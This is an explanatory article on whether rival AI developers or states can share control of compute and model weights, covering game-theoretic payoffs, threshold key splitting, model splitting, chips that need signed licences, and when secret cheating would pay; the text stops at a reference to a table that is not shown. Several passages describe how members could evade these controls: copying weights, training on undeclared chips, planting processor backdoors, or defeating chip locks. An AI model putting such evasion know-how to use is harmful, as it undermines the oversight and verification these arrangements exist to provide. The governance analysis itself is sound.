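# Can rival developers stably share control of AI compute and model weights?

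## What does it mean for rivals to share control of compute or weights?

Under shared control of AI, rival developers (the companies or states that train the most advanced AI models) jointly hold the compute or weights needed to build or run those models, and no member can use them without the cooperation of some number of the others. AI governance researchers have proposed versions of this since at least 2020. They usually hope that rivals who hold the technology together will have less reason to race for it.

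Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have models of roughly equal strength. Each fears that one of the others will get far ahead, perhaps because its AI systems start doing much of its AI research, and then dictate terms to everyone else. So they agree that any training job above a set size needs the consent of at least two of the three, and that the chips will not start it otherwise. This is a 2-of-3 threshold rule. The general form is usually written *k*-of-*n*, meaning that any *k* of the *n* members can act together and fewer cannot.

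The deal is hypothetical, though its parts closely resemble published proposals. Girish Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sketch a way for several parties to share control of the "start switch" for large training runs through digital votes and vetoes. They call the idea speculative and think perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describe a secure processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that could enforce such a rule by blocking a large training run until several states had approved it. They call the device a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

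Whether A, B and C would keep to such a deal is a harder question than whether they would sign it, and the answer depends a lot on what they hold.

### Chips stay put, weights travel

Compute means the AI chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Rivals could share control of either, but guarding weights is very different from guarding compute.

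Chips are fairly easy to monitor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives several reasons for governments to work through compute: large numbers of chips are detectable and easy to count, advanced training requires a great many of them, and their supply chain is concentrated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the largest training runs tend to take place in one or a few data centres. The shared facilities are therefore few, large and fixed in place, and a member who wanted to take the chips would have to move a large amount of hardware.

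*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that if developers learn to pool chips at distant sites, a job that needs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips might run across 20 data centres of 5,000 each, and inspectors would have to watch all 20. But spreading the chips out doesn't reduce the number developers need. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) judges that front-runners will still benefit from vast numbers of chips even if more actors become able to train advanced models.

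Model weights are files, so a thief can copy the whole model while leaving the original in place, and the owner may not notice. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, that preventing theft by a motivated state may be impossible without government help. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a cheat would have to compromise a large number of secured chips to train a forbidden model, whereas compromising one may be enough to extract a finished model.

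If C steals a hundredth of the shared chips, it gets a hundredth of the compute, and the others can count what is missing. If C copies the weights once, it has them for good. The harm to A and B is somewhat limited, because weights are little use without chips to run them on and C's copy will become outdated as the shared model improves. But if C hosts one of the shared data centres, it already has chips within reach.

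### Owning, using and controlling

People often say "shared AI" when they mean one of three separate things.

*Shared ownership* is a claim on the profits. For example, *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI (artificial general intelligence) with wide international shareholding, inside a framework that a government defines. A foreign shareholder would get richer if the company did well, but holding shares would not by itself let that shareholder stop a training run.

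*Shared access* means everyone may use the model. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which the leading state puts its model on other states' secured chips, possibly at a market price. The recipients could run it privately and the leader could not take it back, but nobody could extract the weights or remove the safeguards. This would benefit a state that is behind, but give it no say over the next model.

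*Shared control* means that no one can act alone. The simplest form in Aarne and Petrie's survey is a mutual veto, where each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI compute. The veto is meant to give a lagging state leverage to press a leading one to slow down or share, and they don't expect anyone to use it regularly. They compare it to a less explosive variant of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

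A single plan can mix these. The research group Forethought, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, outlines a multinational project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium, in which votes follow equity. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need a simple majority. On those decisions the US could outvote all its partners put together, so its partners would share ownership without sharing control. Major decisions are another matter: they would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. (The plan also splits the encrypted weights among the founding members and gives each of them access to kill switches, which is a say of a more physical kind.)

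### Why a rival would want this

The best-known argument for sharing control comes from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They argue that if several parties cannot easily share control of one AI system, each has some reason to race to secure a say in how the technology is first used. Easier sharing would remove some of that pressure. For example, developer B may not much want to race, but does so because if developer A won, A alone would decide what happens next. If B had a guaranteed say over what A does, it would lose much less by coming second.

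Sharing control only addresses racing out of fear. A fearful developer gains something valuable from a guaranteed say, but one that races for profit or dominance has to give something up. Critch and Krueger claim only that sharing would relieve the pressure to race "somewhat". There is evidence that this pressure is real. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that high-ranking employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But either fear or commercial ambition would produce a statement like that, so it doesn't settle how much a shared veto would help.

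Critch and Krueger also see a safety benefit in shared control. A group might risk catastrophe to advance its political cause, but it is less likely to go ahead if it needs the consent of a second group that has different causes and the same stake in surviving. They imagine an Alpha Institute that worries about what a Beta Institute will do with a new technology. Alpha gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology and gets the same control over Beta's use in return. The simplest form of shared control is a computer that runs a program only after several users have each entered a password.

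Members who share control of an AI system might shut it down so often that it stops being worth sharing. Once a society depends on the system, members could also abuse their power to threaten a shutdown. And companies that cooperate this closely could collude, gaining the kind of power over other firms and the public that antitrust law exists to prevent.

### When keeping a promise pays

Game theory can help assess whether a deal would hold. An *equilibrium* (short for Nash equilibrium) is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. It may not be any player's ideal outcome, and there may be several. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one of them would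 prefer the other shop.

In the first case, two developers, A and B, have each merely promised not to run the largest jobs. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A breaks it | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 8 by breaking its own and 6 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 2 by breaking and nothing by keeping. So A does better by breaking either way, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to break their promises, which leaves them with 2 each when they could have had 6. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

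Now suppose that racing ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 8, because a lone racer runs a serious risk of losing control of what it builds.

| Stag hunt | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each side does best by doing what the other does, so there are two equilibria, one in which both keep the deal and one in which both break it. Which one they reach depends on trust. If A thinks that B will keep the deal with probability *p*, then keeping it is worth 6*p* to A and breaking it is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Keeping the deal is better only when *p* is above two-thirds, so a developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to keep the deal still does better by breaking it.

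Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to superintelligence is a stag hunt (they say "trust dilemma"), because the race is so dangerous for everyone in it. Roussel and colleagues think the answer depends mostly on how bad each state believes a catastrophe would be compared with the prize for winning. In their model of two states, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states rate that catastrophe as bad enough, pausing is the best choice for both. If they rate it as somewhat less bad, they are in a stag hunt. When they are level in the race and rate the danger low, racing is the only equilibrium. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the 15% figure is based on expert surveys that the researchers describe as uncertain.

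Neither table applies to the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where two players earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both play safe. Leaving disaster aside, both are better off racing, so they have no reason to make a deal. Joint restraint leaves them better off over the whole game only if the maximum risk that an unsafe player can build up exceeds about 13%. Rivals who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether they need a deal.

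Katzke and Futerman's argument and Roussel and colleagues' model both concern states. The payoff tables also apply to two companies if companies rank the outcomes in the same order as states do. That is an assumption, because companies compete for a market and may weigh a catastrophe differently. Extending the tables from two players to three is a bigger step.

### Three ways it can fail

Shared control is meant to be harder to break than a promise. Under the 2-of-3 rule, C cannot start a giant training job on its own. It has to get around the arrangement, which can happen in three ways.

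In a *secret breach*, C might train on undeclared chips or copy the weights while passing every inspection. In a *seizure*, B, which hosts the shared data centre, might send the other members' engineers home, change the locks and work on defeating the chips' controls. Everyone would know within the hour. In an *expulsion*, some members combine to cut another out of control. They can do this without breaking the threshold rule. A and B already hold two of the three approvals, so they can approve each other's jobs and refuse all of C's.

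An arrangement is *stable* if no member, and no group of members able to act together, gains by breaking it, so it has to withstand secret breach, seizure and expulsion. This is a stricter condition than equilibrium, which only requires that no player gains by changing course alone. For example, a deal among A, B and C is an equilibrium if none of them gains by leaving alone, but it is unstable if A and B would gain by leaving together. Two-player games miss this problem because they have no third party to gang up on, so theorists also study contests such as the truel, a duel among three in which each player chooses whom to shoot at, if anyone.

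A 3-of-3 rule prevents A and B from running the big jobs without C, but it also lets C block everything. This could produce the kind of system Critch and Krueger warned about, one that is useless because it is always off.

A member that fears any of this may consider attacking before it happens. A *first strike* is an attack meant to disable a rival before it can act. A first strike on a data centre could be a cyberattack or, between states, a missile attack. *Second-strike capacity* is the ability to retaliate effectively after absorbing a first strike. Nuclear states rely on it to deter one another, and Aarne and Petrie warn that rapid AI progress could undermine those deterrents, giving other states a reason to act early.

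### Companies have courts above them

Suppose that A, B and C are companies in one country. If B locks the others out of the data centre, they sue, a judge can order B to let them back in, and the police stand behind the judge. B would be foolish to try it unless it expected to gain something decisive before the court could act. (With ordinary commercial assets that is far-fetched. With AI that speeds up its own development it is at least worth worrying about.)

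Antitrust law may also forbid the deal itself. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Within a week, four paying subscribers had sued all four companies under antitrust law. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to the agreement, not to a company slowing down on its own. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a pact to slow down can look like competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing safe harbours protect it only in part.

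AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have been unenthusiastic. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, though the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any lab with a concrete concern. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still featured debate over whether cooperation between AI companies needs special protection. Shared control would probably face more antitrust resistance than a pledge to slow down, because each company would hold a veto over its competitors' products, and it may need government approval from the start.

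A government that can approve the arrangement can also pressure the developers in it. In December 2026, the White House and six signatories of its AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, set dates for internal controls, among them an outside auditor by the end of that month, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Courts that protect the rivals from one another would offer them much less protection if their own government wanted the data centre.

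No such authority exists over states. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust to inspect them and enforce the rules, and they propose secured chips partly as a substitute. Without either, the members have to enforce the deal themselves. In the verification-based agreements that Aarne and Petrie describe, states respond to a violation by retaliating in other ways, most likely including ending their own compliance. A pact between an American company and a Chinese one would be closer to this case than to the domestic one, because neither company could count on a court that both governments would obey.

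## How could rivals hold compute or weights jointly?

Even if no court can enforce their agreement, members can physically restrain one another. They can split the key that decrypts the weights among themselves, or fit the chips with locks that open only after several members sign. The details matter a lot because the power a member gets from holding keys or hosting chips can differ sharply from its voting power.

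### Nine founders, six keys

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) specifies who would hold what in the Intelsat-style project described earlier. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build the models. Half of the project's data centres would be in the US and half on the territory of other founders, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

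Decrypting the weights would take six of the nine founders, or two thirds. The US gets one part in nine, the same as New Zealand, so it would need five partners. Any four founders could prevent decryption by refusing, since the other five would be one short. Six of the other eight founders could also decrypt the weights without the US.

The votes work very differently. The US has 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, and the plan reserves 10% for countries that agree not to train frontier models. Non-founders can buy the remaining 23%. Releasing weights and deploying a model are among the major decisions that need two thirds of both the votes and the founders. Everyone but the US has 48% of the votes combined, so the US can block any of these decisions on paper, but it would have no veto over decrypting the weights in practice.

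The project could easily match the key shares to the votes. It could cut the key into 12 parts, give the US four and the other eight founders one each, and require nine parts to decrypt. The US and any five other founders could still decrypt the weights, and any four other founders could still block decryption. But those eight founders together would hold only eight parts, so they could no longer decrypt without the US. Forethought doesn't propose this. Its reason for encrypting the weights is to stop the US from taking full control of the data centres once it has AGI, and the 12-part version would do that equally well.

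The draft treaty appended to the plan has weaker safeguards than the plan. It requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, but drops the separate test for founders. The US would need a little under 15 percentage points more to reach two thirds, and could get them from the non-founders, who hold 33% of the votes. A measure could therefore pass even if all eight other founders voted against it.

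Companies and individuals can buy shares but get no votes, and the draft treaty has no rule for the votes those shares would have carried. If private buyers took the whole 23% and those votes were dropped from the total, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions by itself. The draft also doesn't mention the kill switches or the divided weights.

The plan leaves open whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. If so, a single founder could turn off the data centres running a model that takes six founders to decrypt. Forethought suspects the US wouldn't accept this and suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time if it thinks the others are breaking the terms. A founder that lost faith in the project could then destroy only its own share of the compute.

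Forethought presents all this as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders are also allies. China could buy shares and votes, but as a non-founder it would hold no part of the weights. It would therefore have less physical means of restraining the US than the founders would, even though it has the most reason to distrust the US. However, the method for dividing a key does not require the holders to be allies or states.

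### Cutting up a secret

Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard technique that hides a number in an equation. Suppose A, B and C want any two of them to be able to recover the number 7, and none of them to be able to do it alone. Someone picks a second number at random, say 3, and writes

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means that the numbers wrap round after 10, like the hours on a clock, so 11 counts as 0 and 13 counts as 2. Each member gets the value of *f* at a different point:

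- A gets *f*(1) = 10.
- B gets *f*(2) = 13, which wraps round to 2.
- C gets *f*(3) = 16, which wraps round to 5.

The secret is *f*(0), the value where the line starts. Two points fix a straight line, so any two members can work out the secret. A and B subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which wraps round to 3. One step back from A's share is 10 − 3 = 7. B and C get the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and two steps back from B's share is 2 − 6 = −4, which wraps round to 7. A and C are two steps apart, so the slope is half the difference between their shares. That difference is 5 − 10 = −5, which wraps round to 6, so the slope is again 3 and one step back from A's share is 7.

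One share reveals nothing about the secret. A knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1, but exactly one such line exists for every possible secret from 0 to 10, and A has no reason to prefer any of them. Giving each member a third of a password would be much less secure, because each third would make the rest easier to guess. To require six members instead of two, the equation needs five random numbers instead of one, because it takes six points to fix the curve. In practice, a vastly larger number would replace 11, and the secret would be the key to the encrypted weights, since a key is much smaller than the weights. Copies of the encrypted file could then be stored anywhere.

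Secret sharing, however, only protects weights in storage. To run the model, somebody normally has to rebuild the key, decrypt the weights and load them into the chips' memory, and whoever hosts those chips then has access to the whole model. Consent is also hard to withdraw. If B and C help A decrypt a model and later change their minds, A may have kept a copy. Whoever trained the model had the full weights before anyone encrypted them, so the members also need a way to share control during training.

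### Running a model that nobody holds

One response is to decrypt the weights only inside secured chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a scheme in which a chip would encrypt a model before sending it anywhere, so that only particular other chips could decrypt it. The model is still whole while it runs, though, so its security depends entirely on the casing around the chip.

Another way is to keep the weights apart even while the model runs. A neural network is a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A could run the first third of the layers and send the output to B, which would run the next third and pass its results to C. Researchers proposed something like this in 2018 under the name *model splitting*. They used the term *model completion problem* for the question a thief would face, which is how much training it takes to recover the full model's abilities from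 some of its parts.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent version, in which many strangers pool their computers to train a model and want to sell access to it. They can't do that if any contributor can take a copy. Each contributor holds only one stage of the model, meaning a block of consecutive layers. But a contributor could keep leaving and rejoining under new names, collecting a different stage each time until it had them all.

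One defence against theft is to keep changing the stages so that pieces copied at different times don't work together. For example, if A's stage multiplies its input by 6 and B's multiplies the result by 5, the model multiplies by 30. Doubling A's number to 12 and halving B's to 2.5 still gives 30. But a thief who copied A's stage before the change and B's stage after it would have a model that multiplies by 15 and gives wrong answers. The real method uses large random matrices in place of the 2. The holder of one stage multiplies its weights by the matrix, the holder of the next multiplies its weights by the inverse, and both then discard the matrix.

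Long and colleagues estimate how much this helps when the thief controls a fraction *p* of the computers, the model has *S* stages with *R* copies of each, and the process runs for *T* rounds. With no defence, the thief's chance of collecting a full set is about (*pRT*)^*S*. With the changing stages, it is about (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)^*S* for models whose stages depend on the changes at both their boundaries, as those of transformers do. If the thief controls 1% of the computers and the model has ten stages with two copies of each, then over 1,000 rounds *pRT* is 20, and the thief is practically certain to succeed without the defence. The defence reduces its chance to less than one in a billion.

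The drawbacks were small in their experiments on two open models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. After 10,000 changes, output quality was essentially the same at full numerical precision. Changing the stages every 30 seconds while the model was in use added 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory. During training, it added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to memory. A thief who tried to repair a mismatched set by further training needed at least 60% as much data as training from scratch.

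This offers three rival developers only limited reassurance. The two models have roughly half a billion and one billion parameters, and frontier models are at least hundreds of times larger, so nobody has yet shown that the overheads stay small at that scale. The security estimate also assumes that any attacker, or group of attackers, controls a tiny share of the computers, but three equal members would each control a third. With *p* = 1/3, 3*pR* is at least 1, so the formula no longer guarantees any security.

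The 60% figure has the same problem. Paying for 60% of a frontier training run would deter a hobbyist, but a frontier developer can afford it. By stealing, the developer would save the other 40% and gain whatever it learned along the way.

Three known members could deal with the rejoining problem more simply by each keeping the same stages permanently. But if A, B and C each hold a different third of the model, all three must take part every time it runs, which is a 3-of-3 rule. For a 2-of-3 rule, any two members must hold every stage between them. A could hold the first and second thirds, B the second and third, and C the first and third. Each member would then need to rebuild only the missing third to have the whole model. The experiments by Long and colleagues don't measure how hard that would be.

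They also consider using cryptography for this, including methods that compute on data while it stays encrypted, but judge it too expensive at scale. So for now, rivals who want to run a frontier model jointly have to trust either the host or the chip.

### Chips that need permission

Joint control is simpler for compute than for weights because the members don't have to hide anything. They only need the chips to stop working when enough members withhold consent.

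Petrie and colleagues propose controlling AI chips with *operating licences*. A secured processor beside each chip checks for a digitally signed licence and blocks the chip if there isn't a valid one. A licence might cover all use of the chip or only very large training runs. If someone tries to open the casing, the device wipes its secret keys, and it could also blow a large number of microscopic fuses to ruin the chip.

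The licence that lets the chips run has to expire. The chips' owner controls what reaches them, so it can block a "stop" signal, but it can't forge the signature needed to renew a licence. Petrie and colleagues conclude that letting a licence run out is the only reliable remote off switch. If they are right, the kill switches in the Intelsat-style plan would have to work this way too. With a three-month licence, the chips may keep running for another three months after a member withdraws its consent, but with a one-day licence, a broken cable or a week of difficult negotiations could shut everything down.

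The number of signatures needed to run the chips also settles how many members can stop them. If *k* of the *n* members must sign, then *n* − *k* + 1 can stop the chips by refusing. For A, B and C:

- If one signature is enough, all three must refuse in order to stop the chips.
- If it takes two, any two can stop them.
- If it takes all three, any one can.

In the last case, every member has a veto. A member's choice between these rules depends on whether it fears being unable to stop the others more than being stopped by them. Aarne and Petrie favour a permissive rule for licences that could cut off a particular user. If a signature from any one of several major states is enough, no user loses their chips unless all those states agree to withhold their signatures.

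All of this assumes that the members trust the lock. If A's engineers designed it, B and C will wonder whether they built in a backdoor for A. Aarne and Petrie suggest that mutually suspicious blocs could each build a processor to the same specification and put both in the device, which would lock down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of the security from perhaps 5% of the chip's price to 10%. The blocs would still need a casing that both trust, and might get one by putting one bloc's casing inside the other's.

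### Who can change the rules

A licence is a yes or a no. The members may instead want the chips to follow rules, for example that no training run above a certain size can start without a safety test, and to revise those rules as the technology changes. Aarne and Petrie work through how this might go for a small group of major states, which they call *approvers*. Their basic version has three parts:

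- The chips accept new rules only if every approver has signed them.
- Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months, and the chips lock down unless their owners install a newer one.
- If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

If A, B and C are the approvers, changing the rules takes all three signatures, while keeping the current rules in force takes two. C can therefore block a change, but it can't halt everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

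It is hard to choose how many of the three members should have to sign an extension. If one signature were enough, C could agree with the others on stricter rules after a scare, then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in a few of its data centres. Its chips could not detect that stricter rules existed. If all three had to sign, C could refuse as each deadline approached unless the others met its demands, which would be especially dangerous if C had found a way to bypass the lock on its own chips. Requiring two signatures avoids both problems, but A and B could then withhold theirs together to force concessions from C.

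Aarne and Petrie suggest one technical fix for the secret extension. Each member's signing key would be stored in a secured processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

Requiring everyone's signature also means that the rules can be tightened only if even the least worried member agrees. If A and B think a new kind of training is dangerous and C doesn't, the chips will continue to allow it. Requiring only *k* of *n* votes would fix that, but it would also let a coalition write rules aimed at one member, such as a limit on the type of chip that only C uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules by themselves. (They put this at *n* − *k* votes, but it is *n* − *k* + 1, because if a member had only *n* − *k*, the others would still have the *k* they need.) They add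 that a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate its own vote.

Rules built into the chips have one main advantage: they keep binding a member that changes its mind. To leave, a state would have to start making AI chips without the lock, which takes time and gives the others a chance to react. But the rules bind honest members just as firmly, so if one member secretly finds a way around the lock, its rivals will take longer to get free of it.

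A *baseline ruleset* would make deadlock less harmful. When its rules or licence expired, a chip would fall back to a short list of computations that are always allowed, instead of locking down. Petrie and colleagues mention allowing any computation on a cluster too small to do anything very dangerous, and particular jobs that the authorities have already approved, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards. Hospitals and banks could then keep using the last model while members argued for months about the next training run. This partly answers Critch and Krueger's worry that a jointly held system would always be off. It also makes it easier for members to accept a vote they might lose, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would agree to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

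But a baseline would be very hard to get right. Nobody can force an owner to update the baseline, so a loophole in the first version may be permanent, and a model that looked harmless when the members approved it may turn out to be harmful.

No one has yet built a complete device of this kind. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to have weaker security and support only simple rules.

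### A budget instead of a switch

In the schemes described so far, members' consent turns chips on or off. In *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), consent instead releases a measured amount of compute. The proposal concerns a single AI agent already in use, such as one that allocates a city's electricity, and the people it affects. In each period, these people spend a special currency to support or oppose letting the agent run. If support is high enough, the system issues a signed licence for a set amount of compute, with an expiry date. The agent stops when the compute runs out or the licence expires. More support gives the agent more compute, up to a safety limit that support cannot raise.

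They count support in a way that favours numbers over wealth. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

*S* = (√*x*₁ + √*x*₂ + …)²

In their example, five supporters who give 4 each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 has a strength of 36. The supporters win even though they gave only 20 in total. Starting the agent also takes a bigger margin than keeping it running, so that it doesn't switch on and off repeatedly as opinion shifts.

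Rival developers could adopt the metered licence fairly directly. A and B might approve a training run of a fixed size for C, which would need their approval again for more. The voting formula would suit them less well. If A and B spend 4 each in favour of a run, their combined strength is 16, so C must spend 16 to match them, twice what they spent together. C would need only 8 if it could vote through two subsidiaries registered as separate members. Chandra and colleagues assume that somebody has verified that each participant is a distinct person, and they exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm, which members of a frontier AI pact would mostly be worried about.

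They point out that in every scheme of this type, whoever holds the key that signs the licences controls the chips, whatever the voting rules. If A, B and C vote by an elaborate formula but an official in A's capital signs the result, A is in control. The signing key itself therefore needs a threshold, so that no one can issue a licence without the required number of members.

### Shares without keys

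The shareholding model in Nick Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* relies on the law. One version has a single American company, perhaps with a 20% cap on the shares that any one foreign country can hold. The company might have several classes of share, carrying 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, to separate profit from control. A foreign government with a fifth of the one-vote shares could become very rich but have almost no say in the company's decisions.

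Even a large block of votes doesn't give a shareholder physical control of the machines. The company runs the data centres, and the host government can forbid it to release a product or order it to stop developing more advanced models. Bostrom would have that government promise not to nationalise the company, and he hopes it would keep the promise because many powerful people, at home and abroad, would lose money if it didn't. He would also put some data centres and perhaps copies of the weights abroad, where the host government couldn't easily seize them. Shareholding uses institutions that already exist, whereas secured chips and split models mostly don't exist. But it protects shareholders only as far as the host government respects their property rights in AGI.

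Bostrom seems to see the weakness, because he suggests a version with keys in an appendix. A group of countries would each send regular signed messages to the American data centres, which would keep running as long as enough messages arrived. In his example, any two thirds of the countries could halt the data centres. With nine countries, that would take six, so the data centres would run as long as at least four kept sending messages. In the Intelsat-style plan, four discontented founders could keep the weights locked. Bostrom's rule is much more favourable to the host, which probably makes it more acceptable to the host.

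The table compares these arrangements. It assumes that the locks work and that the members haven't already made copies.

| Arrangement | Who can act alone | Who can block | Who has physical custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat-style plan: stored weights | Nobody; any six of the nine founders can decrypt, with or without the US | Any four founders | Each founder has one part; after decryption, the host of the chips has the whole model |
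| Intelsat-style plan: data centres | The US, on routine decisions | Any one founder, if each can use the kill switches alone | The US has half; other founders have half |
| Model split in three, one part each | Nobody | Any member | Each member has its own part |
| Chips that need *k* of *n* signatures to run | Any member if *k* is 1; otherwise nobody | Any *n* − *k* + 1 members | The host of the chips |
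| Rules in the chips, with three approvers | Nobody can change the rules | Any one approver can block a change; any two can let the rules expire | The host of the chips |
| Metered compute budget | Whoever holds the signing key, unless the key has a threshold too | Opponents who bring net support below the required margin | The company running the agent |
| Share ownership | The company, within the law | The host government, or holders of enough votes | The company, within reach of the governments that host its data centres |
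| Share ownership with signed messages from nine countries | The company, while at least four countries send messages | Any six of the nine countries, or the host government | The company, within reach of the governments that host its data centres |

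## When would a member gain by breaking the agreement in secret?

A member that secretly breaks a shared-control agreement may get far enough ahead to win before the others notice. But if they notice early, they will probably stop complying too, and the resulting race could go badly for everyone. Aarne and Petrie built a small model to work out when the risk is worth taking. They describe its two players as major powers or blocs, so the model needs some adjusting before it fits companies or three members.

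In the model, each player gets 1 as long as both keep the agreement. If one secretly breaks it, the other eventually finds out and abandons it as well, and the two race without restrictions. What the cheat can expect depends on three numbers:

- *W* is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
- *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, such as a war or the loss of control over AI.
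- *p* is the chance that whoever broke the agreement first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The cheat therefore gets *W* only if it avoids catastrophe and then wins, and the agreement holds when

*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A member would gain by cheating only if its chance of winning, *p*, were above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74.

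The result depends heavily on *W*. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on *p* drops to 0.56, and the chance of catastrophe would then have to rise to about 33% to bring the limit back up to 0.75. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put *W* anywhere from 2 to 10, while one that mostly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. Their 10% chance of catastrophe is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than that.

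If the danger *d* is high enough, even a member that is certain to win (*p* = 1) would do worse by cheating than by keeping the agreement. This happens when *d* is above 1 − 1/*W*, which is a third if *W* is 1.5 and a half if *W* is 2. If *W* is 3, the threshold is two thirds, so at a risk of 40% a cheat who was sure to win would still gain, with an expected payoff of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 instead of 1. In practice, the threshold slightly understates the temptation to cheat because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, a cheat with a commanding lead could slow down and make its AI safer, which would lower *d*.

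### When losing isn't the end of the world

The model treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede that this assumption is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They also concede that correcting it would make cheating more tempting.

Suppose that losing is worth 0.3. The cheat now gets something even if its gamble fails, and the condition in their example becomes

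0.9 × (1.5*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)) < 1

The limit on *p* falls slightly, from 0.74 to about 0.68, but it could fall much further for companies. A company that loses the race may still have customers, staff and a share price. If losing is worth 0.6 to it, the limit is about 0.57. On the other hand, a court could fine a company that cheated or force it to hand over what it gained. That would lower *W*, but the model includes no punishment other than the race.

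The condition can also apply to three equal members if *p* means the chance that the cheat beats both of the others. In an even race, each member would then have a one-in-three chance of winning instead of one in two, so quick detection could push *p* lower than it could with two members. But the winner would dominate two rivals instead of one, which may make winning worth more. It isn't obvious which effect is bigger.

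### Catching a cheat in time

Detection matters because its timing affects *p*. If B discovers C's secret training run in the first week, B can start racing almost immediately and the two are roughly level, so *p* is close to 0.5. If B finds out a year later, C may be too far ahead to catch.

To estimate roughly how good detection must be, suppose B either catches C early enough to make the race even or catches it too late, in which case C is certain to beat B. If *q* is the chance that B catches C in time, then C's chance of beating B is *p* = 1 − *q*/2. The table shows how large *q* must be for the agreement to hold.

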